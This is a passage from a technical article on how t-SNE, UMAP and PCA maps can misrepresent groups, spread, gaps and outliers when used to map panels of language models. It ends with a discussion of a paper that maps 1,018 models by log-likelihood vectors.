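When n is large, r is tiny. Any pair with an edge then has a target close to 1, whatever the edge's weight, and any pair without an edge has a target of 0. UMAP in effect uses only whether two points are neighbors, not how close they are. In a dataset of cells from the worm *C. elegans*, the stated objective implies an average repulsion weight of 0.9999, but the largest actual weight was 0.0043.

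Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by reversing the weights in the worm data, so that each cell's most distant neighbor in the graph counted most and its nearest counted least. The map looked much the same, and they judged it slightly better. They also gave UMAP 1,000 two-dimensional points, spread evenly over a ring with a visible width. UMAP started from the correct layout and had no dimensions to reduce, but it squeezed the ring almost to a thin line. This happens because neighbors with a target near 1 keep pulling together until they nearly touch. The same pull explains why UMAP maps often contain crisp strands. Some of the worm cells formed a strand on the UMAP map but clearly spread in two directions on a PCA map.

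*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about repulsion. It adds that applying the full repulsion in UMAP's stated objective produces poor maps in practice, so UMAP seems to work partly because of the sampling shortcut.

Panels of language models are often too small for the near-binary result to hold. With 15 neighbors and the typical sum of 3.9, a UMAP map of 1,018 models would have r = 0.02. Edges of weight 0.2 and 1 would have almost the same target, 0.91 and 0.98. With 32 models, r is about 0.6 and the targets are 0.25 and 0.62, so they still reflect differences in closeness. UMAP therefore behaves differently on large and small panels, even at identical settings.

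McInnes and colleagues also advise care with datasets of fewer than 500 points, where the approximate neighbor search and random sampling can produce poor layouts. Several of the model panels described so far have between 19 and 77 models.

### Why group size on the map says little about spread

Both methods rescale distances separately around each point, which removes most of the information about how spread out a group is. In the earlier case where B's models are 0.1 apart and A's are 1 apart, with the developers still 2 apart, each B model still has two equally near neighbors and three equally distant ones. A perplexity of 3 still requires an affinity of 0.44 for each sibling and 0.04 for each other model, so the table of affinities and the best t-SNE map stay the same. UMAP's weights don't change either, because subtracting the distance to the nearest neighbor sets every sibling's weight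 to 1.

Wattenberg and colleagues show the effect with two groups of points in a plane, one ten times as spread out as the other. On the t-SNE maps, the groups look about the same size because of the way t-SNE sets its bandwidths. A lack of room on the map can't be the cause, since the original data were already two-dimensional.

A more extreme experiment placed one group inside another. Both had 75 points centered on the same place in 50 dimensions, but the inner group was 50 times more tightly packed. At perplexity 30, the map showed the outer group surrounding the inner one, but the inner group appeared far too big. At perplexity 50, the outer points formed a ring around the inner group. A reader who saw only that map could mistake the outer points for a one-dimensional loop.

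UMAP's local scaling has a similar effect. Damrich and Hamprecht cite work by Narayan and colleagues, who found that UMAP spreads out dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. Strong attraction between neighbors also shrinks groups, even where the density is uniform, as in the ring experiment.

On a model map, a dozen slight variants of one open model could therefore fill as much space as a dozen separately trained systems. A reader can compare how much two developers' models vary by using the average distance within each group in the distance matrix, but not by using the area each group covers on the map.

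### Why the placement of groups is weakly determined

The t-SNE objective barely depends on how far apart distant models are. At the bandwidth of 0.78 from the six-model example, a model at distance 4 gets about 1/200,000 of the affinity of a sibling at distance 1, and a model at distance 8 gets far less. If those distant models have close neighbors of their own, both models' affinities are effectively zero in both directions, so the objective treats them alike even though one is twice as far away.

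The forces on the map also do little to determine where distant groups sit relative to each other. Once two groups are well apart, the attraction between them is close to zero and the repulsion falls roughly with the cube of the map distance. Swapping two distant groups, or moving one to the opposite side of the map, barely changes the objective, so groups tend to stay where they land during the first steps.

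A t-SNE map can preserve some information about larger distances if perplexity is high enough. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. At lower perplexities the three groups looked equally far apart, but at a perplexity of 50 the map showed the true arrangement fairly well. When they increased each group to 200 points, none of the perplexities they tried showed this arrangement well.

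This is probably because a point in a group of 50 has only 49 others in its group. At a perplexity of 50, t-SNE has to assign some of the point's affinity to other groups, and it assigns more to the nearer one. In a group of 200, t-SNE can reach a perplexity of 50 or 100 using only points from the same group. Model panels often mix developers that have two or three models with developers that have twenty. t-SNE uses one perplexity for all of them, so a model's neighborhood may extend beyond a small group but stay within a large one.

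Even the affinity between models in different groups may not reflect the size of the gap between the groups. If A and B in the six-model example were 20 apart instead of 2, a perplexity of 3 would produce the same affinities, 0.44 and 0.04, and hence the same map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* builds on this kind of insensitivity to prove general results about how strongly separated the groups on a map can look.

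### Patterns from random data

Local scaling can also create groups where none exist. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions, and the t-SNE map at perplexity 2 showed pronounced clumps. Even in random data, every point has a nearest neighbor, and a perplexity of 2 puts most of the weight on its closest one or two. t-SNE then pulls these chance pairs and chains together.

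At perplexity 30, the same data formed an even disc without clumps. That was a fair picture, because random points in 100 dimensions are all about equally far apart. Wattenberg and colleagues consider it more accurate than any linear projection, which would show a dense center that the full space lacks.

UMAP is prone to the same error when n_neighbors is low. When McInnes and colleagues ran it on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, small values of n_neighbors turned sampling noise into apparent structure, which they compare to the constellations people see among the stars. They say the effect weakens as the sample grows, and that detecting it remains an open research problem.

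These results make low settings hard to interpret on model maps. A researcher who expects families of three or four models has good reason to choose a perplexity of about 3, since a higher value would blur families that small, but a low perplexity also produces small clumps from noise.

### Does UMAP preserve the overall arrangement better?

UMAP has a reputation for preserving global structure, the arrangement of whole groups relative to one another, better than t-SNE does. McInnes and colleagues write that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the global structure", citing pictures in which, for example, clothing and footwear separate more clearly. But they also advise readers interested mainly in global structure to consider other methods.

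Becht and colleagues made a stronger case for UMAP in 2019, in *Dimensionality reduction for visualizing single-cell data using UMAP*. They compared the methods on three large collections of cells. They measured how well distances on the map correlated with distances in the full space. They also tested reproducibility by mapping random subsamples and checking how well the coordinates agreed with those on the full map. UMAP did better on both measures, and they suggested that its optimization was sensitive to global features of the data.

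Kobak and Linderman (2021) disputed this explanation in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*. In the software that Becht and colleagues used, t-SNE started from random positions while UMAP started from a spectral layout. The comparison had therefore changed two things at once. Kobak and Linderman reran it with both kinds of start for each method and otherwise kept the original settings. The three figures in each cell below are for the three collections:

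| Method and start | Correlation of distances | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

Both methods do badly from a random starting layout and much better from an informed one. With an informed start, neither is consistently ahead, although t-SNE is much more reproducible on the third collection. The starting layout therefore accounts for most of the advantage that Becht and colleagues attributed to UMAP. Even the best runs have correlations of only 0.28 to 0.70, so an informed start doesn't make distances on the map reliable.

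A simpler test shows why the starting positions matter. Kobak and Linderman took 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. From random positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. From informed positions, both reproduced the circle. Linderman and Steinerberger had already seen t-SNE tangle a straight line. During the early phase, parts of the line contracted across one another, and the later steps could not separate them. Points attract only their near neighbors, so no force guides a point around an obstacle to the correct side of the map.

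Later theoretical work does not support the original explanation. The effective objective that Damrich and Hamprecht derive depends almost entirely on the neighbor graph when there are many points, so global distances have little influence on it. Kobak and Linderman report that UMAP makes groups denser and leaves more white space between them than t-SNE does, but that t-SNE produces very similar pictures if the program keeps some exaggeration throughout the run. The wider gaps on a UMAP map therefore mostly reflect stronger attraction. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) still states that UMAP preserves global structure better than t-SNE.

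Both sides of this dispute used datasets of hundreds of thousands of cells, and neither tested panels of language models. The argument about starting positions should also apply to language models, since the forces are the same, but the effect may be larger or smaller on a panel of a few dozen models.

When the starting positions are random, the arrangement of groups can depend on the seed, the number that initializes the program's random choices. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. At perplexity 2, two runs gave an intact circle and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At perplexity 50, all five runs gave the same picture apart from rotations and reflections. UMAP needs a seed even with a spectral start, because it samples edges and repelling points at random. McInnes and colleagues accept that its maps will differ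 from run to run.

Starting t-SNE from PCA removes most of this randomness. *Preserving global structure*, from the documentation of the widely used program openTSNE, illustrates how this brings related groups back together. The overall arrangement then comes largely from the first two PCA axes and shares their limitations. For example, two groups of models that differ only along the third axis start on top of each other. t-SNE may still separate them, but which side each group ends up on has no meaning.

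## Does a gap on the map mean that two groups of models behave differently?

A gap on a PCA map of Euclidean distances means that the two groups behave differently, because PCA never lengthens a distance. On a t-SNE or UMAP map, a gap is reasonable evidence that two groups exist, but its width doesn't show how much they differ. t-SNE provably separates groups that are well separated in the full space, but it can produce the same wide gap when models from different groups are barely farther apart than models from the same group.

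Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) write in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* that analysts frequently use such maps to study how clusters relate to one another, although the maps often misrepresent the distances between clusters.

### Proofs that t-SNE separates real groups

Linderman and Steinerberger prove that early exaggeration shrinks each group on the map, under three conditions. First, any two members of a group must have a minimum affinity:

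pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10 · n · size of the group)

Second, the exaggeration factor α and the step size h, which controls how far the points move at each step, must satisfy

1/100 ≤ α · h · (sum of i's affinities to its own group) ≤ 9/10

Third, all points must start very close together. Each group then shrinks exponentially fast until its diameter is at most a constant times

h · (α · (sum of i's affinities to other groups) + 1/n)

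Data can meet the first condition without containing any real groups. In the six-model example at perplexity 5, every pair has the same affinity of 0.033, so the affinities don't distinguish the two developers' models. The data still meet the condition, which requires only 0.0056. Linderman and Steinerberger acknowledge that their definition allows groups that clearly aren't clusters. In those cases, the limit on the diameter is too loose to be informative.

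Their theorem also doesn't rule out two groups shrinking onto the same spot, though they consider this extremely unlikely from a random start. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) prove that the groups stay apart under stricter conditions. Each group must have a typical squared distance b between its members. For some number γ, the squared distance between any two members must be at least b/(1 + γ), and each member must have at least 51% of its group within a squared distance of b. The squared distance between points in different groups must be at least 1 + γ·log n times the larger of the two groups' values of b, where n is the total number of points. No group may be smaller than a tenth of the average size.

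Under these conditions, and with suitable settings, at least 99% of random starts produce a map on which each point is at least twice as far from every point outside its group as from any point inside it.

Groups described as "well separated" can differ only slightly. Arora and colleagues illustrate their result with ten bell-shaped clouds of points in many dimensions, whose centers are half a radius apart. In such data, the squared distance between two points is close to 2R² plus the squared distance between their clouds' centers, where R is the radius. That is about 2R² within a cloud and 2.25R² between clouds, so points from different clouds are only about 6% farther apart than points from the same cloud. PCA merges the ten clouds. t-SNE correctly separates them, but the white space on its map makes the difference look much larger than 6%.

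Neither proof covers a typical model map. Linderman and Steinerberger state that the shrinking breaks down once α times h reaches roughly the number of points. With the usual values of α = 12 and h = 200, the product is 2,400, more than twice the 1,018 models on the largest map described so far. Arora and colleagues require the number of groups to be much smaller than the fifth root of the number of points, which is about 4 for 1,018 models. They also set the bandwidths from nearest-neighbor distances instead of from a perplexity.

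Li and Mossel note that both proofs describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, and that the final map looked significantly different in their experiments. They also studied points on a high-dimensional sphere after removing a thin band around the equator. Their experiments suggest that t-SNE separates the two remaining caps, but that within each cap it places most points next to others that were not close to them on the sphere. A map can therefore show a real gap and still misplace the points on either side of it.

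### Why a constant in the distances disappears

Both proofs start from groups in the data and show that groups appear on the map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* asks the reverse question, whether groups on the map imply well-separated groups in the data. The answer is no, because adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE output unchanged. With the constant included, the affinity is

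p(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(dᵢₖ² + C) / 2σᵢ²)

Each exponential is multiplied by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. It cancels at every bandwidth, so the program finds the same bandwidths for the required perplexity. The affinities and forces therefore stay the same, and the program draws the same map if it uses the same starting positions and seed.

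A set of points with the enlarged distances always exists. We can construct one by giving each model its own extra axis, on which every other model is at zero, and moving the model √(C/2) along it. Any two models then differ by √(C/2) on each of their two extra axes, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

### The six models with 100 added

In the six-model example, the squared distance is 1 between models from the same developer and 4 between models from different developers. Adding 100 to each makes them 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20, a difference of 1.5%.

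The silhouette score measures how well separated given groups are relative to their spread. For one model, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The model's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole dataset is the average over all models. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the groups are barely separated.

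| Added to every squared distance | Distance between siblings | Distance between developers | Silhouette score | Share of first PCA axis | Gap on t-SNE map, perplexity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 71% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 0.37 | 58% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 0.11 | 31% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 | 21% | 3.2 |

The change alters the PCA map. Adding 100 raises each of the five eigenvalues by 50, so the first goes from 5 to 55 and the other four from 0.5 to 50.5. The first axis then holds 21% of the variance, close to the 20% it would hold if all five axes were equal. If the vertical axis separates A1 from A2, the map places those siblings 10.05 apart and the two developers only 6.1 apart horizontally, so the separation between developers no longer stands out.

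In every row of the table, the best t-SNE map still puts all three A models on one spot and all three B models on another, so its silhouette score is 1.

### How general the problem is

Theorem 3 of *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* extends this to any dataset divided into groups of at least two points. For any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset with ε times the original's silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps (layouts in which the forces on each point balance) at every perplexity. The proof shrinks all the distances and then adds a constant. Shrinking the distances doesn't change the maps either, because t-SNE's bandwidths shrink with them.

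Corollary 4 covers the extreme case of two equal-sized groups. For any silhouette score between 0 and 1, there is a dataset with that score, and all of these datasets can produce the same map, on which the score is exactly 1. The table above is a small example.

Theorem 5 shows that nearly identical datasets can produce very different t-SNE maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce for the same number of points, there are two datasets that can produce them and whose squared distances agree to within any tolerance. In a demonstration with 200 equidistant points, different changes of no more than 1% to the squared distances led to strikingly different maps.

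The theorem relies on deliberately chosen changes, so it shows that tiny differences can produce clear groups, not that they usually do. Random points in many dimensions are also nearly equidistant, and t-SNE tends to draw them without clumps unless the perplexity is low. A clear gap at a moderate perplexity therefore suggests a consistent pattern in the distances, even if the differences are very small.

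The researchers also built an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. They scaled the squared distances between cells so that the largest equaled a small number ε, added 1 to all of them, and used classical MDS to find points with the resulting squared distances. With ε at 0.01, the farthest two cells would be at most 0.5% farther apart than the nearest two. The t-SNE maps of the real cells and the impostor were almost impossible to tell apart, but a plot of the distance matrix showed much weaker groups in the impostor. Both datasets had the same order of distances, so a check that compares only neighbor rankings can't detect the problem.

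Many researchers reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE. The cancellation is then no longer exact, because PCA drops some of the dimensions that carry the constant. But in tests on 1,000 points from two bell-shaped clouds, datasets with very different silhouette scores produced similar maps even after PCA.

### Where language models could pick up a constant

Measurement noise can add such a constant. Li, Kluger and Landa (2025), in *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise*, analyze profiles that contain independent random errors. If rᵢ is the squared length of the error in profile i, the measured squared distance is approximately

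true squared distance + rᵢ + rⱼ

This holds when the errors average zero and are spread over many entries. If the errors are about equally large in every profile, they raise all squared distances by about the same amount.

Li and colleagues don't discuss language models, so applying the formula to them is an inference. A profile built from one sampled answer per prompt combines the model's average answers with random deviations, which are independent between models. If all the models vary about equally from one attempt to the next, sampling should add nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Averaging ten answers per prompt should divide that amount by ten.

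Suppose collecting one answer per prompt adds 100 in the six-model example. Ten answers would then add 10, and a hundred would add 1, as in the table. The silhouette score would rise from 0.015 to 0.37 as the researchers collected more answers, but the t-SNE map would stay the same.

Real noise would not cancel perfectly, because the formula leaves out a random remainder that differs from pair to pair. With noise of this size spread evenly over D independent entries, the remainder is typically about 100/√D. That is 1 with 10,000 entries but 10 with 100, which would be enough to hide the difference of 3 between the developers. Profiles made of text probabilities should largely avoid sampling noise, because the models score fixed passages instead of generating answers.

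### The case for ignoring the constant

If the constant is only noise, ignoring it is useful. Lee and Verleysen (2011), in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*, described the same property years earlier and considered it a strength. They note that in many dimensions, squared distances bunch around a large common value. For points from a bell-shaped cloud in M dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distances is √(2/M) of their average, which is 100% in two dimensions but only 4.5% in a thousand. Distances on a flat map can't bunch this tightly, so a method that tries to copy them will fail, but t-SNE can discard the common value and match the differences that remain.

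Lee and Verleysen also note that the largest constant that can be removed is the smallest squared distance in the data, so near-duplicates, such as two scans of one document, can nearly cancel the benefit. They propose treating all distances below a threshold as equal.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* acknowledges that this exaggeration may help filter out noise. One of its experiments increased the number of dimensions of two bell-shaped clouds of points from 250 to 4,000. The distance matrix came to look almost uniform, but the t-SNE map still showed the two real groups.

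The source of the constant therefore determines whether the t-SNE map misleads. If the constant is sampling noise, the models' average answers still differ as much as in the original six-model matrix, and t-SNE recovers groups that the noisy distances obscure. But the constant could also come from real behavior, if each model has many peculiarities that no other model shares, like the private axes in the construction above. Switching from A1 to A2 would then change the answers almost as much as switching from A1 to B1, and the map would not show this.

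Researchers could distinguish these cases by profiling each model twice, with fresh answers each time. The squared distance between a model's two profiles estimates the constant that noise adds. In the example with 100 added, a result near 100 would point to noise, and a result near zero would mean that the siblings do behave very differently.

### When noise differs between models

Noise that is larger for some points than for others doesn't cancel, and it can create gaps in a map where the data have none. Li and colleagues placed points on a circle in 10,000 dimensions and added noise that was much larger at some places on the circle than at others. t-SNE drew several disconnected blobs instead of a circle. When they estimated each point's noise and subtracted it from the squared distances, t-SNE recovered the circle.

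For the six models, the same formula can put the members of one group closer to the other group than to each other. Suppose that the answers of each A model vary from attempt to attempt, with r = 50, while each B model gives the same answer every time. The squared distances become 101 between two A models, 54 between an A and a B model, and 1 between two B models. The three nearest neighbors of every A model are then the B models, even though its average answers are closest to those of the other A models. This could happen if researchers query some models at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

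### Does UMAP avoid the problem?

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, UMAP produced qualitatively similar maps of the real cells and the impostor dataset, but the positions of the groups changed. Small changes to 200 equidistant points also produced very different UMAP maps. UMAP therefore seems to share t-SNE's weakness without having its exact invariance.

The formulas for UMAP's graph explain both results. Adding a constant to the squared distances preserves their order, so each model keeps the same nearest neighbors and the graph keeps the same edges. Only the weights change, because they depend on differences between ordinary distances, which the constant alters. With n_neighbors set to 3, a model with neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 3 has weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the weights to 1, 0.46 and 0.13. On large panels this change should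 have little effect, since random sampling makes the map depend mainly on which edges exist.

### Real groups that t-SNE hides

A missing gap doesn't prove that two groups behave alike, either. *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents five datasets, with between 58,000 and 11 million points, in which most strong affinities lie within known groups. The t-SNE maps showed none of the main groups. Three looked like a diamond made of many small pieces, one was nearly a ball, and one was a tangle.

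Yang and colleagues tried to make the groups appear in the three smallest datasets by using perplexities from 10 to 150, different curves for the map affinities, and two other optimization programs. The programs often found a lower value of the t-SNE objective, but the groups still didn't appear. Another method did show them, on maps that scored worse on the t-SNE objective. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is the objective itself. The other method is their own, later published in *Stochastic cluster embedding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), so the comparison isn't independent, but the failures of t-SNE don't depend on that comparison.

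Yang and colleagues also checked whether real data meet the conditions of the two proofs. In a common set of handwritten digits, 48% of pairs of points from the same group fell below Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum affinity. In a dataset of two crescent-shaped groups, 92% did, because points at opposite ends of a crescent have almost no affinity. None of the datasets tested had the separation that Arora and colleagues require, for any value of γ.

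t-SNE can still produce a good map when the data don't meet the conditions. It groups the digit images in Linderman and Steinerberger's own example well, even though they also violate the minimum affinity. The five failures also come from datasets far larger than any panel of language models. With 58,000 points, a perplexity of 30 covers a tiny part of each group, so t-SNE can break a large group into fragments. With 32 models, the same perplexity covers almost the whole panel, and the greater risk is that separate groups merge.

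## How much does the map depend on which models are in it?

Adding a few models to a panel can change a map a lot, because every method places each model relative to the others. PCA is most sensitive to extreme models, which can largely determine an axis. t-SNE tends to obscure how extreme a model is, but it can fail to show real groups when a new model becomes the nearest neighbor of many others. Near-copies of a model can also change t-SNE and UMAP maps by filling the limited neighborhood these methods give each model.

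### Why t-SNE hides outliers

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* defines an outlier number, which measures how far the most extreme point stands apart. It is the width of the widest empty strip between one point and all the others, divided by the largest distance between any two of those others (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). An outlier number of 50 means the gap is at least 50 times as wide as the rest of the data.

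Theorem 9 proves that no t-SNE map can have an outlier number above about 3.27 for a large panel, or 3.37 for 32 models, whatever the data or perplexity.

This happens because t-SNE assigns even a remote model a full share of affinity, so an outlier's affinities to the other models add up to at least 1/(2n). Its affinities on the map fall roughly with the square of its distance from the other models. Once that distance is four times the width of the rest of the map, the outlier's map affinities add up to no more than about 1/(8n). Attraction then outweighs repulsion and pulls the outlier back.

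Suppose model C is added to the six-model example at distance 100 from every other model. At perplexity 3, t-SNE splits C's affinity equally among the six, as it would at distance 10 or 10,000, and assigns almost none of their affinity to C. The best t-SNE map places C 2.1 units from each developer's spot and the two spots 3.2 units apart, so C appears closer to both developers than they do to each other. The outlier number falls from 50 to 0.4.

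Tiny differences in distance can also determine where t-SNE places an outlier. If C were 100 from the A models and 100.01 from the B models, t-SNE would shrink C's bandwidth until nearly all its affinity was to the A models, and C would appear beside them.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* reports experiments in which the outlier number on t-SNE maps rarely exceeded 0.2 and some outliers landed among the other points. One test used 5,050 records of financial activity, including 50 fraudulent ones that were all outliers relative to the ordinary ones. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest.

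Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, found a similar problem with images. They ran t-SNE on a neural network's internal representations of animal and vehicle photographs and of texture images, which fit none of the photographs' categories. Some of the textures landed inside compact groups such as deer or trucks.

UMAP also hides distant outliers, and is more likely than t-SNE to place them deep inside a group. UMAP gives even an extreme outlier a strong link to its nearest neighbor, and its documentation warns that too many such outliers can artificially connect the data. The disconnection_distance setting removes links longer than a chosen distance.

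### How an extreme model takes over a PCA map

PCA has the opposite fault. With C in the panel, the first axis separates C from the other six models and accounts for 99.9% of the variance. The two developers are separated only along the second axis, by 1.83 units on a map 100 units wide. A second outlier in another direction would determine the second axis, and all six original models would appear at one point. The two axes would still account for close to 100% of the variance, so a caption reporting that figure would make the map look nearly perfect.

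*Cauchy robust principal component analysis* (2022) shows that a single outlier's influence on the first PCA axis and the variance along it can grow without bound as the outlier moves away. A common check for outliers is to look for points far from the plane of the map, but outliers can tilt the plane toward themselves and go undetected, as in an example in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017).

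Researchers can limit extreme values before they draw a map. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* raised the lowest 2% of log-probabilities to a common minimum, because extremely low values had a large effect on the distances between models. This understates how unusual the models with extreme values are but makes the others easier to compare.

### How a model in the middle can hide two groups

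A single point in the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE map more than a distant outlier can. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* describes a test on 400 points drawn from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed two clear groups, but adding one point at the average of the 400 made them disappear. The same happened with larger samples of up to 5,000 points. The PCA map kept both groups, because a point at the average doesn't change the directions of greatest variance.

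The added point has this effect because, in many dimensions, most points are closer to the average than to one another. Two points at distance R from the average, in perpendicular directions, are 1.41R apart. The point at the average therefore becomes the nearest neighbor of almost every other point, which reduces the affinity between members of the same group.

In the original six-model example, a model M with the average profile would be 1.08 from every other model. Siblings are only 1 apart, so M would not be any model's nearest neighbor. Adding 100 to every squared distance between the six models doesn't change their t-SNE map, but it puts M 6.5 from each of them, closer than siblings, which are now 10.05 apart. At perplexity 3, A1's affinity is then 0.70 for M, 0.065 for each sibling, and 0.057 for each B model. Its affinity for a sibling is only 1.13 times its affinity for a B model,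 compared with more than 11 times without M.

Theorem 7 proves that adding one point at a dataset's average can erase all evidence of groups from a t-SNE map at perplexity 1. It compares two datasets with the same even number of points. In one, all points are equally far apart, so any division into groups has a silhouette score of 0. In the other, two equal groups have squared distances of 1 within a group and 3 between groups, which gives a score of 0.42. Once the point is added to each, the two datasets have exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. This is because, at perplexity 1, every point's affinity goes entirely to its nearest neighbor, which is the added point in both cases. Few people would use so low a perplexity, but the experiments found similar damage at typical settings.

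The researchers also tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, with each article encoded as 1,024 numbers. They split the articles into two clusters and added 220 points designed to connect them, each made by averaging one cluster's center with ten random articles. On the t-SNE map, these points, about 10% as many as the articles, roughly halved the topics' silhouette score, which measures how well the topics are separated. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not reduce the separation.

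In a test with 1,000 points, a single central point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shapes of the groups considerably.

A merged model, made by combining the weights of several models, could play this part on a model map. Nobody appears to have published a test of this with language models. Averaging weights does not necessarily average behavior, and a merged model with many peculiarities of its own would not be close to the rest. A reference point for the panel's average would meet the condition exactly, so researchers should add it only after the other models are placed.

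A model between two groups can also look like a clear member of one. Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from two overlapping clouds in a plane, made a t-SNE map, and held it fixed while they added one more point. As they moved that point from 47% to 48% of the way between the two centers, its best position on the map jumped from one group to the other. A merged model could jump in the same way after a slight change in how it was merged.

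### When a model has more copies than the perplexity

Public collections contain many fine-tuned copies of popular models, which users have trained a little further. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* took 1,000 of its models from the most downloaded on a public leaderboard, a rule that does not limit how many are copies of the same model.

The nearest neighbor of Meta's Llama 3 8B has a KL divergence of 0.003 from it, and the tenth nearest has a divergence of only 222. For Google's codegemma-2b, even the nearest neighbor has a divergence of 1,655. The map uses a perplexity of 30 for both models.

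Suppose A1 in the six-model example has 40 fine-tuned copies. These 41 models are 0.1 from one another, 1 from A2 and A3, and 2 from the B models. If the perplexity is 30, A1 has more equally near neighbors than that, so t-SNE divides practically all of A1's affinity among its copies and leaves almost none for A2 and A3. The only remaining ties are A2's and A3's affinities for A1 and its copies, so the map would contain little information about how the copies relate to the rest of the panel.

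Conversely, according to its documentation, UMAP can place identical points in different regions of the map if a point has more duplicates than n_neighbors. This can happen because each duplicate's list of neighbors has room for only some of the others. A setting called "unique" removes the duplicates before UMAP builds its graph.

PCA counts every copy as a separate model, so 40 copies of A1 move the average toward A1 and give its differences from the other models more influence on the axes.

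### When a family is smaller than the perplexity

The same enlarged panel causes a different problem for developer B. B1 has only two siblings, so at perplexity 30 t-SNE has to include developer A's models among its neighbors. t-SNE assigns 0.16 of B1's affinity to each sibling and 0.68 to the 43 A models combined, so most of the affinity goes to models twice as far away as the siblings.

Changing the perplexity can fix the affinities for one family, but not for both at once. At perplexity 3, 94% of B1's affinity goes to its siblings, but all of A1's still goes to its copies. The perplexity must exceed 40 before any of A1's affinity goes to A2, and by then about 84% of B1's goes to A's models.

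*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) found a similar conflict in a dataset with eight classes. At the default perplexity of 30, t-SNE split classes into several pieces. The researchers estimated that the worst-affected class would need a perplexity of at least 1,331 to stay in one piece. But at the larger of their two estimates for this class, three other classes were no longer well separated.

On small panels, it is hard for t-SNE to avoid counting models from other families as neighbors. Qiao and colleagues include eight Claude models, four Gemini models and five from each of four other families. A Gemini model has only three others in its family, so at perplexity 10 more than a quarter of its affinity must go to other families, whatever the distances are. A Claude model has seven others in its family, so its share could be as low as 7%. Gemini models could therefore appear more mixed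 with other families than Claude models because there are fewer of them.

### Choosing the panel and redrawing the map

To make a panel fair, researchers should set the rule for selecting models before they see the map. To compare developers, they could include the same number of models from each developer and only one version of each base model. To study what people download, they should include many copies of popular models, but they should not count the area those copies fill on the map as evidence of variety. The rule should also cover old or unusual models, such as gpt-2 in Qiao and colleagues' panel.

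In a leave-one-out redraw, researchers remove one model, recompute the map, rotate or flip it to match the original as closely as possible, and measure how far the other models have moved. This can show how much the map depends on the removed model. If removing a model makes two groups appear, that model was probably hiding them. On a PCA map, a large change in the axes would suggest that the removed model is extreme.

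Most single models should make little difference to a t-SNE map. Liu and colleagues added one point to samples of 1,000 to 5,000 points from four kinds of data. The other points typically moved by 3% to 7% of their distance from the center of the map, and usually by less in larger samples. The added points were probably ordinary members of the data, so this result is consistent with the damage from a point at the average. Liu and colleagues also started the second run from the first map, so they tested whether an existing layout holds, not whether a fresh run would find it again. For a model map, it makes sense to try both starting from the existing map and starting fresh.

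Removing one model at a time would not reveal the effect of A1's copies, because removing any one copy leaves the other 39. Researchers therefore also need to remove all the copies of a base model together, and then each family in turn.

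## What does the map of 1,018 language models show?

The map in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* tends to place related models near each other, and distances between the full log-likelihood vectors support this grouping. The map doesn't show how much models in different regions differ or how similar models within a region are. The paper's strongest result, its prediction of benchmark scores, comes from the full vectors, not the map.

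### The models and the texts

The paper, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2025 ACL conference on computational linguistics, covers openly available models, nearly all with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers labeled 571 of them as Llama models and 232 as Mistral models, together almost four-fifths of the total. Most of the models come from a leaderboard that stopped in June 2024, so the map shows little about later models.

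The 10,000 passages come from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The researchers used a version without copyrighted material, cut its first million documents into chunks of up to 1,024 bytes, and drew passages at random. The sample includes 2,353 passages from web pages, 1,763 from biomedical articles, 1,172 from arXiv papers and 925 from program code on GitHub. According to the paper, other texts would produce a different map, and a larger share of code would show code models in finer detail.

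Scoring all the passages with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Each new model needs only one such run, however many models are already in the panel.

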